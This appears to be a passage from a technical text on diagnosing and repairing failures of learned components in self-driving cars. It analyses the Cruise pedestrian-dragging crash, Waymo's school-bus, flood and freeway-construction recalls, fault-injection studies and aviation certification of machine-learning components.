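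Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, separate two aims that are easy to confuse: reproducing a failure and avoiding it. They study a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles, and define two kinds of explanation for a crash:

- A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that still causes the same crash when all the others are gone.
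- A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal from the full scene changes the outcome.

In their example, the car crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are together sufficient for the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 can take its place. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so together they form a necessary explanation, although they could not cause the crash by themselves. An engineer who found only the first set might remove obstacle 3 and wrongly conclude that it was irrelevant.

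With 19 obstacles there are more than 500,000 possible sets to remove, so the program has to choose promising ones. It tries 50 random changes and records which ones alter the outcome. It then scores each obstacle 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest set it found that includes the obstacle and changes the outcome. The program removes obstacles in order of score until the outcome changes, then looks for a smaller set among those it removed.

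Yaacov and colleagues tested this on 1,500 failures, 100 in each of 15 track settings across two simulators. They barred the program from removing the obstacle the car had hit, because that answer would have been trivial. The program always finds a necessary explanation if one exists, so they measured how many simulation runs it needed. It needed fewer than an exhaustive search in every setting, but the reduction varied widely. On one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles it took 60 runs instead of 264, while on a MetaDrive track with 19 obstacles it took 324 instead of 340.

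They also used the explanations to search for a similar scene in which the car avoids the original failure, with a limit of 400 runs. In LiteRacer, both this method and random search succeeded every time, but the explanation-based method found scenes closer to the original. In the harder MetaDrive scenes, it had the highest success rate of the three methods compared, but it did not always succeed.

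The definition counts a crash into a different obstacle as a changed outcome, so a changed outcome isn't always a safe one. The method also assumes that the same scene always gives the same result, which is often untrue of complex driving simulators. Finding that obstacles 1 and 3 in the scene contributed to a crash helps an engineer design further tests, but it does not show what is wrong with the network.

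### Looking inside the learned component

Once an investigation has narrowed the cause to a detector, engineers may have hundreds of images of missed pedestrians and not know what they have in common. One method, HUDD, groups the failures by how the network responded to them. It calculates how much each internal unit contributed to the output for each failed image, then clusters images with similar patterns. Engineers can then inspect a few images from each cluster for a shared feature. A later method, SAFE, compares features extracted by a separate, general-purpose image network, so it doesn't need access to the detector's internals.

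The clusters point to possible causes but don't establish them. Suppose 18 of the 22 missed pedestrians in one cluster (82%) wore dark coats. If 80% of all pedestrians at that time of year wear dark coats, including those the detector found, that share is unremarkable. Engineers need to compare the miss rates for pedestrians with and without dark coats. Better still, they can edit the images to change only the coat and run the detector again, which is another intervention. The clusters can also change with the analyst's choice of network layer, similarity measure and number of clusters.

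Training-data attribution tries to trace an output back to the examples that shaped it. The direct test is to remove an example, train the network again and compare the outputs. Because this is expensive, influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

change in loss on x ≈ (1/n) · g(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(z)

x is the failed image, z the training example to remove and n the number of training examples. The loss measures how wrong the network is, g is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and H describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. A negative result means removing z should improve the output for x, so z may be mislabelled or misleading.

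The formula assumes that training has reached a single well-defined optimum. Large networks do not meet this condition, because their training can end at many different parameter values. For a network with 10 million parameters, H would have 10¹⁴ entries, so practical methods have to approximate it.

Retraining is also a noisy check, because training is partly random. Suppose removing one image raises a pedestrian's score by 0.002, while changing only the random seed typically moves the score by 0.05. Engineers would need about 5,000 trainings with the image and 5,000 without it to make the effect twice its standard error. Removing a whole group, such as every image from one labelling contractor, may have a far larger effect and is much easier to test. Neither procedure can point directly to a gap in the data, because the missing images were usually never collected.

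### Injecting errors on purpose

Instead of replacing a module's output with the correct one, an experiment can deliberately corrupt it. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) insert errors, which they call hallucinations, between perception and control, regardless of what might cause them. The simulated car must cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approach from the left.

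The study included 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them. The reported odds imply that about 1.3% of the simulations without injected errors ended in a collision.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with no injection |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle disappears | 5.2 times |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.9 times |
| Positions rotate around the car | 2.5 times |
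| A vehicle that does not exist appears | 2.2 times |
| Information arrives late | 1.8 times |
| Distances are wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

These averages combine very different effects. Rotating positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, while no leftward rotation had a significant effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Hiding or inventing the third vehicle in the line made collisions rarer. Nascimento and colleagues attribute many of these differences to the layout of the junction, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

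They also report that injection reduced the smallest distance between vehicles, but this result is hard to accept. For permanent errors, the program chose at random at the start of each run whether the error would occur, with probabilities from 1% to 50% that average 18.2%. The smallest distance averaged 8.62 metres without injection. Even if it had been zero in every run with an active error, the average with injection should have been about 7.05 metres, yet the reported average is 6.89. Something besides the injected errors must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results look more plausible, since errors with a probability of 1% or 5% did not significantly raise the odds of a collision and more frequent ones did.

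An experiment can also fail because the injected error never takes effect. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in tests of learned controllers for simulated robot arms. Its program records whether each requested fault occurred before it judges the result. The program attempted all 74 applicable combinations of task, controller and fault, and obtained valid evidence for 63. In 82 valid runs, the robot violated a safety requirement, for example by letting go of an object before the receiver was ready, but still finished its task. Counting only failed tasks would have missed these violations.

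An injection experiment can measure how often an error leads to a collision, but even a well-run one can't establish what caused a particular collision. Suppose a missed vehicle leads to a collision in 6% of the crossings where it occurs, and a delay does in 2%. If a fleet makes 100,000 crossings, with missed vehicles in 100 and delays in 2,000, the expected number of collisions is 6 from missed vehicles and 40 from delays. Delays cause more collisions, even though each is less dangerous, because they are more common. To blame a missed vehicle for a particular crash, an investigator needs to confirm from the log that the system missed it, then re-run the event with that error corrected and find that the collision no longer happens.

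### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane. A driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, then hit her, stopped, and moved again, dragging her about 6 metres while she was trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

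Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, redacted to protect business information, and a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline. The main events are below, with times relative to the Cruise car's impact.

| Seconds | Sensed | Classified and tracked | Decided |
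|---|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The woman and the Nissan, both in clear view | Both correct, with predicted paths that could meet | Keep accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hitting her | Pedestrian | Continue at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | Her landing in the car's lane | Intermittent | No braking |
| −0.25 | Occupied space ahead | Unknown object | Brake and steer right |
| 0 | Mainly her raised leg, as the car's body blocked the laser scanners' view of the rest | An object at the car's side | Treat the impact as a side collision and pull over |
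| 1.83 | Her legs, in the left camera's view | Legs detected briefly, never classified or tracked | Move off to complete the pullover |
| 5.8 | Wheel rotations that disagree | Degraded vehicle state | Stop |

The Cruise car's perception was working before the Nissan hit the woman. The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that could meet, but it checked only whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's. It did not account for the possibility that the two would collide and one of them would end up in the Cruise car's lane. Exponent lists this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor.

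Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. Koopman concludes that the car could have stopped in time by reacting as soon as the pedestrian was in its lane. But she had only just landed there 0.78 seconds before impact, which leaves the software no time to process the sensor data. Realistically, the car had to respond to the Nissan hitting her, which happened 2.9 seconds before the car itself did. Exponent says that even this might not have prevented the collision. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, which implies that a brake command up to 2.1 seconds after the Nissan's impact would have been early enough.

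The dragging had different causes. The collision software used the object's last tracked position to determine what kind of impact had occurred. That position was wrong, so the software recorded a side impact and made the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Exponent calls this misidentification of the impact the root cause. It rules out the intermittent classification as a contributor to what the car did after the impact, because the software treated every non-vehicle object as it would a pedestrian. Replacing the classifier's output with a perfect label would therefore not have changed the car's response, but replacing the tracked position with the correct one would have triggered the emergency stop.

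The map also had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software kept looking for somewhere to stop even though the car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where a pullover is supposed to end. Exponent calls this a contributing factor. If a correct map would also have kept the car still, as the analysis implies, then correcting either the impact position or the map would have prevented the dragging, and averaging over the two orders of making these corrections would give them equal credit. Calling one error the root cause and the other a contributing factor is then a judgement about which matters more, perhaps because a misplaced impact is dangerous in more situations than one wrong lane edge.

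A change to the procedure might have prevented the dragging without correcting either error. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that Cruise could have required remote staff to confirm that a car could move again after hitting a pedestrian. This car moved again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some impact and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman also criticises the software for effectively discarding its record of a person it had tracked for more than 35 seconds, much as Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions in Tempe. A rule that treated a vanished pedestrian as possibly under the car could have kept the car from moving even though the software had the wrong impact location.

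Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the incident. Koopman takes this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies as well as defects. Exponent's brief excluded Cruise's wider safety systems and culture, so the root cause it identified is the technical error that led most directly to the dragging. It does not explain why Cruise released a car that could make that error.

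### When one network does the whole task

Exponent could reconstruct these steps because Cruise's system stored a predicted path, an object's position and a type of impact as separate records. Some newer systems use a single network that turns sensor data directly into a path or control commands. If a car with such a system had dragged the woman, investigators might have found no record of a "side impact" and no position to correct before rerunning the event.

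Interventions outside the network still work. Investigators can remove a truck from the scene, as in ROCAS, or search for necessary obstacles with the method of Yaacov and colleagues, which treats the controller as a black box. They can also corrupt the input images or delay the controller's commands. Nascimento and colleagues suggest that the errors they inject would affect end-to-end networks too, but their program alters a list of objects, and a network that takes in raw images has no such list. Investigators would first have to translate "a vehicle disappears" into a convincing change to the images.

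Many end-to-end networks also produce intermediate outputs, such as detected objects or a map of occupied space. These can show that information about a pedestrian was present in the network, which helps rule out the possibility that the camera never captured her. They do not show that the network used the information. In the NeuroNCAP tests, for example, the uncorrected planners usually hit stationary vehicles that their networks had detected well enough for a simple braking rule to avoid.

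Whether an intermediate output affects the planned path depends on how the network is built. If the planner takes the object list as its input, engineers can correct the list and see whether the path changes, just as they would with separate modules. If the list comes from a side branch that the planner does not use, correcting it has no effect on the path. In some networks, the planner uses both the list and features that the correction leaves unchanged, so correcting the list may change the path only partly.

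Verbal explanations need the same test. A network that outputs "slowing for the pedestrian" may have learned to produce sentences that fit the scene while something else determines the braking. Engineers can remove the pedestrian from the images and check whether the sentence and the braking both change. If the sentence disappears but the car still slows, the explanation was wrong about that event. If both change, the pedestrian affected the braking, but the engineers still don't know which part of the network to repair.

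## Fixing a learned component and checking the fix

Engineers can often change a dangerous behaviour without knowing which part of a network produces it. If a detector misses people in dark coats at dusk, its developers can retrain it, but they can also make the car drive more slowly past parked vans or keep it off streets with parked vans after sunset. They then have to check whether the change worked, and Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026 suggest that this is harder than making the change.

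### Five kinds of remedy

| Remedy | Use for the people missed at dusk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | Add labelled images of people in dark coats | Can break cases that used to work |
| Changing the surrounding rules | Slow down beside parked vans after sunset | Acts only on what the car has recognised |
| Adding a monitor | Brake for any solid object the laser scanner finds ahead | Causes false alarms and may share the detector's blind spots |
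| Narrowing the ODD | Suspend service on those streets after sunset | Leaves the weakness in place and depends on predicting the conditions |
| Changing human support | Let the car send doubtful scenes to a remote worker | Confident errors never reach the worker, who can also be wrong |

Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) is usually the fastest response, because a company can close a street to its cars within hours. Retraining takes longer because it requires new images, labels and tests. A company can do both, restricting the cars first and lifting the restriction once the retrained component is ready. It can also go back to the previous software release, though this brings back any errors the newer one had corrected.

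The effects of changing a rule are easier to predict than those of retraining a network, since an engineer can read the rule and look up what depends on it. Monitors are harder to get right. Suppose that each day a fleet drives 100,000 kilometres and its detector dangerously misses ten people. A monitor that catches nine of them but also brakes unnecessarily once every 500 kilometres would cause 200 false stops a day.

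### Why retraining breaks cases that used to work

Suppose the old detector errs on 500 of 10,000 test images and the new one errs on 400. The new version may have fixed 100 errors and introduced none, or fixed 250 and introduced 150. Developers can tell which happened only by comparing the two versions' results image by image.

Breakage happens because all images share the same parameters. When a small training step raises the score of an image z, the score s of any other image x changes by approximately

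change in s(x) ≈ η · g(x)ᵀ · g(z)

Here η is the size of the step, and g(x) is the direction of parameter change that raises the score of x fastest. If the directions for x and z partly agree, the score of x rises too, and if they partly oppose each other, it falls. Suppose training raises the score of the man in the dark coat from 0.31 to 0.60. The score of a post in shadow, which resembles him, rises from 0.45 to 0.52, above the threshold of 0.5, so the car now brakes for the post. The score of a woman in a pale coat falls from 0.53 to 0.48, so the detector now misses her. Including similar images in the training data helps, but training minimises the total error, so it will introduce a few new misses if doing so corrects a larger number of errors.

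Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured this effect in image classifiers. Even when the new version made fewer errors overall, it got some images wrong that the old version had classified correctly. They call these errors negative flips, and reduced their number by rewarding the new network for agreeing with the old one on images the old one had got right. The experiments used ordinary photographs, so they do not show how often negative flips occur in a car.

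In the example with 150 broken images, the overall improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the difference of 100 errors has a standard error of about √(250 + 150) = 20. The new version could still be more dangerous, for instance if most of the repaired images show people far from the road and 40 of the broken ones show children at the kerb.

Developers check for failures introduced by retraining with a regression suite, a set of cases that every new version must still handle. They can't require that no image gets a worse result, because hardly any retrained network would pass. A workable compromise is to allow no new failures on a short list of critical scenes and to set statistical limits on the rest. But testing a detector alone can miss failures elsewhere in the car, because other software may depend on details of how the detector behaves. The same applies to any module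 whose output another module uses.

### The school-bus recall of 2025

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus, is extended. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, explains why the company's cars stopped for such buses but then drove on too early.

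Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had been present for some time without causing the behaviour. Then an August 2025 release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on to clear the way.

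| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release with the changed predictions |
| Mid-September | The release is in broad use |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and proceeds before the stop arm retracts |
| 25 September | Date of the first of 12 citations that Waymo links to the behaviour |
| October | Engineers analysing a rise in such events identify the behaviour and write a fix |
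| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders a hotfix, outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The hotfix reaches all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages |
| 14 November | Date of the last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the report |

This was a regression between modules, in which a feature that had worked with the old predictions stopped working with the new ones. Of the fault classes listed earlier, it therefore best fits a mismatch between components. Waymo doesn't disclose whether it had retrained or redesigned the predictor, and the new predictions may well have been better on average.

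The hotfix made staying still for a bus with active signals a higher priority than getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo doesn't mention reversing the change to the predictions. If the new priority works, it didn't need to, because the car should wait even when a prediction is wrong. The same update also included unspecified improvements to behaviour around school buses, so an outsider couldn't attribute a fall in the number of events to the new priority alone.

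By the time the Safety Board met, every affected car had been running the hotfix for at least 15 days, so the recall did not change how the cars drove. Waymo's filing mentions that the board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but it gives neither the human rate nor Waymo's own.

In a letter of 20 November, three days after the rollout ended, the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" (Austin ISD, 2025). It demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, noted that the letter listed 19 incidents, and asked Waymo whether it had complied with the district's demand, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*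 (2025), the company believed that its recent fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service.

The district's count of 19 incidents and Waymo's count of 12 citations could both be accurate. Waymo counted only citations that it traced to this behaviour, and the remaining incidents may not have led to a citation or may have had another cause. The rollout was also incomplete for most of the period the letter covers, so the total of 19 is weak evidence against the hotfix.

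### Buses passed after the repair

Better evidence comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based on video. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

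Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a prompt to the company's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past, this time travelling in the same direction as the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. There was no collision, and nobody was hurt.

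The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the question or answered too quickly. The software also allowed one person's answer to release the car. A different design could require a second opinion before a car passes a bus, or keep the car stopped while its own sensors detect an extended stop arm. People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed, so the Waymo car might compare well with local drivers even though it broke the law too.

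The January event differs from the one in the recall, in which the software miscalculated that the car was in the way. In January, the car waited and moved only after a human replied. A third kind of event may have started the federal investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a Waymo car that approached a stopped bus from a side street on the bus's right, stopped at first, then crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off and drove away along its left side. The car may have had a poor view of the lights and the stop arm because it approached at a right angle, although NHTSA doesn't give this as the cause.

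All three cars did the same thing, but repairing one cause may not affect the others. Suppose cars wrongly pass a bus in 10 of every 10,000 encounters. In 6 the software miscalculates that it is impeding someone, in 3 it fails to recognise the signals, and in 1 a remote worker gives a wrong answer. A perfect repair of the miscalculation still leaves 4 wrongful passes. It could also lead to more wrong answers from remote workers, because cars that used to drive on would now wait, and some would send a remote worker a prompt. Engineers might conclude that the repair had failed if they checked only whether cars still passed buses, or that the problem was over if they checked only whether the miscalculation had stopped.

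On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to review whether the remedy in recall 25E084 was adequate and to find the causes of incidents that occurred after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025. NHTSA's earlier investigation had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after that date. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the query covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

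A majority after the remedy sounds damning, but the period after it was also much longer. If s is the share of incidents that came after the remedy and e is the share of bus encounters that did, then

rate after / rate before = [s / (1 − s)] / [e / (1 − e)]

The new predictions had been in broad use for about 9 weeks when the hotfix was completed, and about 36 more school weeks passed before the query opened. If the number of encounters was the same each week, e is 36/45, or 0.8. If 60% of the incidents came after the hotfix, the rate fell to 0.375 of its earlier value. If 90% did, the rate more than doubled. In its summary, NHTSA wrote only "a majority", which fits both cases. The agency marked the total as confidential in its opening document, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

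Even a large fall in the rate would not settle the matter in Waymo's favour, because NHTSA describes the remedy as making the cars stay still for these buses, and many cars evidently did not. The majority is therefore good evidence that the behaviour continued, but it does not indicate which cause was responsible.

Conventional repairs fail too. In the two weeks before the Waymo query, NHTSA opened two others. One concerns Ford pickups whose rear-view camera image could freeze; after dealers updated the software, five owners reported frozen images again. The other concerns loose hardware inside battery packs for trucks and buses, where manufacturers repeatedly had to widen their recalls. But an inspector can check a battery pack by opening it and looking for loose parts, whereas checking the school-bus software takes a large number of encounters with buses.

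### Restricting operation while a repair is pending

Waymo's next two recalls began with restrictions on where the cars could drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. More training images of floods would have done little to help, because the car had detected the water but responded to it unsafely.

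On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude further conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It recalled 3,791 vehicles and listed the restriction as an interim remedy. NHTSA's reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), included the heading "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the restriction may not have been tight enough.

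The third recall, of 3,871 vehicles, concerned roadworks on freeways. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix on two days in April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognized and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, about three weeks before it decided on a recall.

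Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Its final remedy addressed both possibilities. In the amended report, filed on 2 July, Waymo describes software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may already be inside one. It had also improved its handling of planned closures and given remote staff more ways to help. Cars began to return to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had the new software.

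The entries resumed in the autumn. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. A day later, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company stopped freeway rides in all its markets.

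Waymo's last attempt to narrow the operational design domain (ODD) before the recall failed. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), Waymo changed its scope of operation on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures. Three days later, three cars drove through lanes that road crews had marked off with cones. These were among 11 such incidents since 1 October, which led Waymo to recall about 4,500 vehicles.

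A restriction like this works only if somebody knows about the closure in time. A company can load planned roadworks into its maps, but crews also start late, move cones and close lanes after a crash. Floods pose the same problem because they can begin before the weather controls react. Restricting every freeway removes the need to predict freeway closures, but the company then gets no new evidence from driverless freeway trips that a repair works. This may be why Waymo continued freeway testing with trained staff behind the wheel.

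### The blank fields in the recall reports

American manufacturers report recalls on a standard form with fields that suit parts such as a brake hose or an ignition switch. Waymo filled in those fields as follows in its three reports.

| Field | School buses (25E084) | Flooded roads (26E026) | Construction zones (26E035, amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated percentage with the defect | 100% | 100% | 100% |
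| Part number | N/A | Blank | Blank |
| Description of the cause | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Warning that can occur beforehand | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Explanation elsewhere in the report | Changed predictions led cars to treat themselves as obstructions | None for why the cars did not stop | Wrong priorities and/or failure to recognise the zone |

Companies sometimes leave the cause field blank but explain the cause elsewhere in the report. The school-bus report has a clear explanation under the description of the defect. The flood report only describes the behaviour, so outsiders can't tell whether the software underestimated the water's depth or had no rule for stopping. In the construction-zone report, the "and/or" remained even after Waymo deployed its final remedy.

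NHTSA seems to accept this. In its letter about the flood recall, it demanded the missing remedy but didn't mention the missing cause. It didn't mention the missing cause in its letter about the construction zones either, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). NHTSA can still ask for causes in an investigation. In the school-bus case, it requested the contributing factors, failure mechanism and failure mode for each kind of behaviour.

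The 100% figure is also much less informative than it would be for a mechanical part. If 2% of a batch of brake hoses have a weak seam, 2% of the cars are at risk. All the affected Waymo cars have the same weakness, and the risk depends on how often they encounter the situation that exposes it and how often they then fail. These reports have no field for either number.

### What would show that a repair worked

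The most useful missing number is exposure, the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked for this number for each vehicle in December 2025, but neither the recall report nor the summary of the new query gives it. Waymo had noticed in October 2025 that the rate of such events was rising, so it evidently has some way to measure exposure.

Mileage is a poor substitute for the number of encounters with school buses. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its first investigation, but most of those miles were nowhere near a school bus. Adding service at night, when few school buses run, would lower the fleet's violations per mile even if the software did not improve.

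The conditions before and after the repair also need to match. Waymo's statement that it had received no citations since March covers about seven months, but most schools were closed for roughly eleven weeks of that period, leaving only about 20 school weeks. Other conditions can change, such as the mix of cities, the share of two-lane streets and the number of buses with cameras that record offenders. A violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices and pursues it. The first known event, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

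The comparison is harder still for construction zones. The report lists 13 entries in April and May, and 11 in the weeks after 1 October. Between those periods, Waymo added freeway service in Austin, and the recalled fleet grew from 3,871 to about 4,500 vehicles. The entries also came in clusters, with five on one day, seven on another and three on each of two more. If the software misreads one set of cones, every car that passes can make the same mistake. Investigators should therefore count both the closures handled correctly and the cars that handled them.

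The acceptance criterion should be on record before the results come in. Otherwise the company can choose the comparison that suits it. It can compare its cars with human drivers if the cars still pass some school buses, or with its own worst month if they pass more than human drivers do. Waymo considered human violation rates when it decided on the school-bus recall, but it did not publish a limit that the repaired software had to meet. Under its freeway ban, California requires Waymo to show that its corrective actions are effective, but the state did not specify in its public statement how few entries would be enough.

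Suppose NHTSA and Waymo had agreed on a limit of 1 violation in 1,000 encounters. By the 3/n rule from the section on error limits, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the fleet was within the limit. If each of the 2,895 vehicles met a stopped bus once every ten school days (an invented figure), the fleet would have about 290 encounters a day and could finish the test in 11 school days. Testing against a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 104 school days, more than half a school year.

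At that rate, 20 school weeks would contain about 29,000 encounters. If Waymo had checked every one and found no violation, the true rate would be below about 1 in 9,700 with 95% confidence. But Waymo reported only that it had received no citations. If one violation in four leads to a citation, the bound rises to about 1 in 2,400, which could still be a good result, depending on the limit. The bound also assumes that Waymo did not change the relevant software during those months.

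One of the causes could remain even if no failures are found in 29,000 encounters. Suppose cars send a prompt to remote staff in 1 of 50 encounters. The 29,000 encounters would then include only 580 prompts, and even if a full check found no wrong release among them, the rate of wrong releases could be as high as 1 in 190 prompts. To find out whether remote answers are now reliable, Waymo would have to test them separately, for example by sending its staff recorded scenes for which it already knows the answer.

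Checks should also use data from outside the car. If the software doesn't recognise a bus, the company's count may leave out both the encounter and the violation. Stop-arm cameras on school buses can record such cases, as one in Austin did in January. Waymo and the school districts could match the times and places in the bus recordings with the cars' logs to estimate how many encounters each source misses. They could also sort the remaining violations by cause to learn whether the November hotfix had failed or had repaired only one of several faults.

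## Fault reporting and approval in aviation and medicine

Aircraft equipment and most diagnostic software need an authority's approval before use, so regulators in aviation and medicine must decide in advance what evidence makes a learned component acceptable. They also run reporting systems for problems that occur after approval. In contrast, no federal agency approved Waymo's driving software before the cars went into service, because US vehicle makers certify their own products.

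### Why the trace from requirement to code breaks

Conventional aircraft software follows a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. Suppose a requirement is to sound a warning if the aircraft is below 800 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers break this into detailed requirements, programmers write code for each one, and testers derive tests from the requirements. Records link these steps in both directions, so engineers can find requirements that were never implemented and functions that nobody requested.

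Testers also measure how much of the code their tests have run. If some code has never run, either a test is missing or that code serves no requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this measure doesn't work for a neural network. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test image can produce 100% coverage. Requirements can't be traced to code either, because, as with the pedestrian detector, no lines of code correspond to "find the runway".

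The amount of evidence required depends on the software's design assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Adding more of the usual tests doesn't help a learned component reach a higher level, because those tests produce the wrong kind of evidence.

### What EASA asks for instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its replacement "learning assurance". Applicants must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They must also show that the component meets its requirements and copes with new inputs and disturbances. The table matches each of the main demands, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, with the conventional evidence it most resembles.

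| Conventional software | Trained runway detector |
|---|---|
| Detailed requirements for the code | Requirements for the data, including completeness and correct labels |
| Links from each requirement to lines of code | Links from each model version to its data and training run |
| Measured coverage of the code | Performance on independent data from the intended operating conditions |
| Checks on the program that runs on board | Evidence that moving the model to the aircraft's computer did not degrade it |

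If a detector misplaced a runway, the links between model and data would let investigators look up which images and labels had trained that version. They couldn't tell from the records alone which of those images caused the error.

EASA also wants quantifiable limits on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than in testing. One simple limit applies to a model tested on n independent images that had no influence on its development:

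true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Here δ is the accepted probability that the limit is wrong. With 2,212 images and a δ of 5%, the square root adds 2.6 percentage points to the measured rate. But if those images show only 79 runways, and the detector either succeeds on every image of a runway or fails on every one, n is effectively 79 and the square root adds 13.8 points.

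For now, EASA excludes components at levels A and B, and accepts only models that developers train on labelled examples before deployment and then leave unchanged. It expects explanations suited to engineers and to pilots, and recordings that investigators can use after an accident. It does not relax the requirements for a learned component just because the component is a small part of a larger system.

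These demands are still mostly guidance. EASA (2026) dates its current concept paper to March 2024 and its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, to November 2025. Comments on the rules closed in March 2026, and the agency had not published its responses as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A planned second proposal would adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and systems that may operate with no person present.

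### The joint standard and the American approach

SAE International and the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment (EUROCAE) are writing a more detailed industry standard, known as both ARP6983 and ED-324. It treats one or more models, together with the processing of their inputs and outputs, as a single "machine learning constituent". Developers define requirements for the constituent, manage its data, design and verify the model, and then apply the existing software and hardware standards to it. They must also confirm that the installed version performs like the trained one.

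According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, the first edition covers only level C and below and only models that do not learn in service. It excludes human factors and information security. The presentation describes a deployed model as "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, but it also treats safety as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted error. Together, these statements imply a limit on the error rate, as for the stop-sign detector, so a qualified model that misses one runway is not necessarily faulty.

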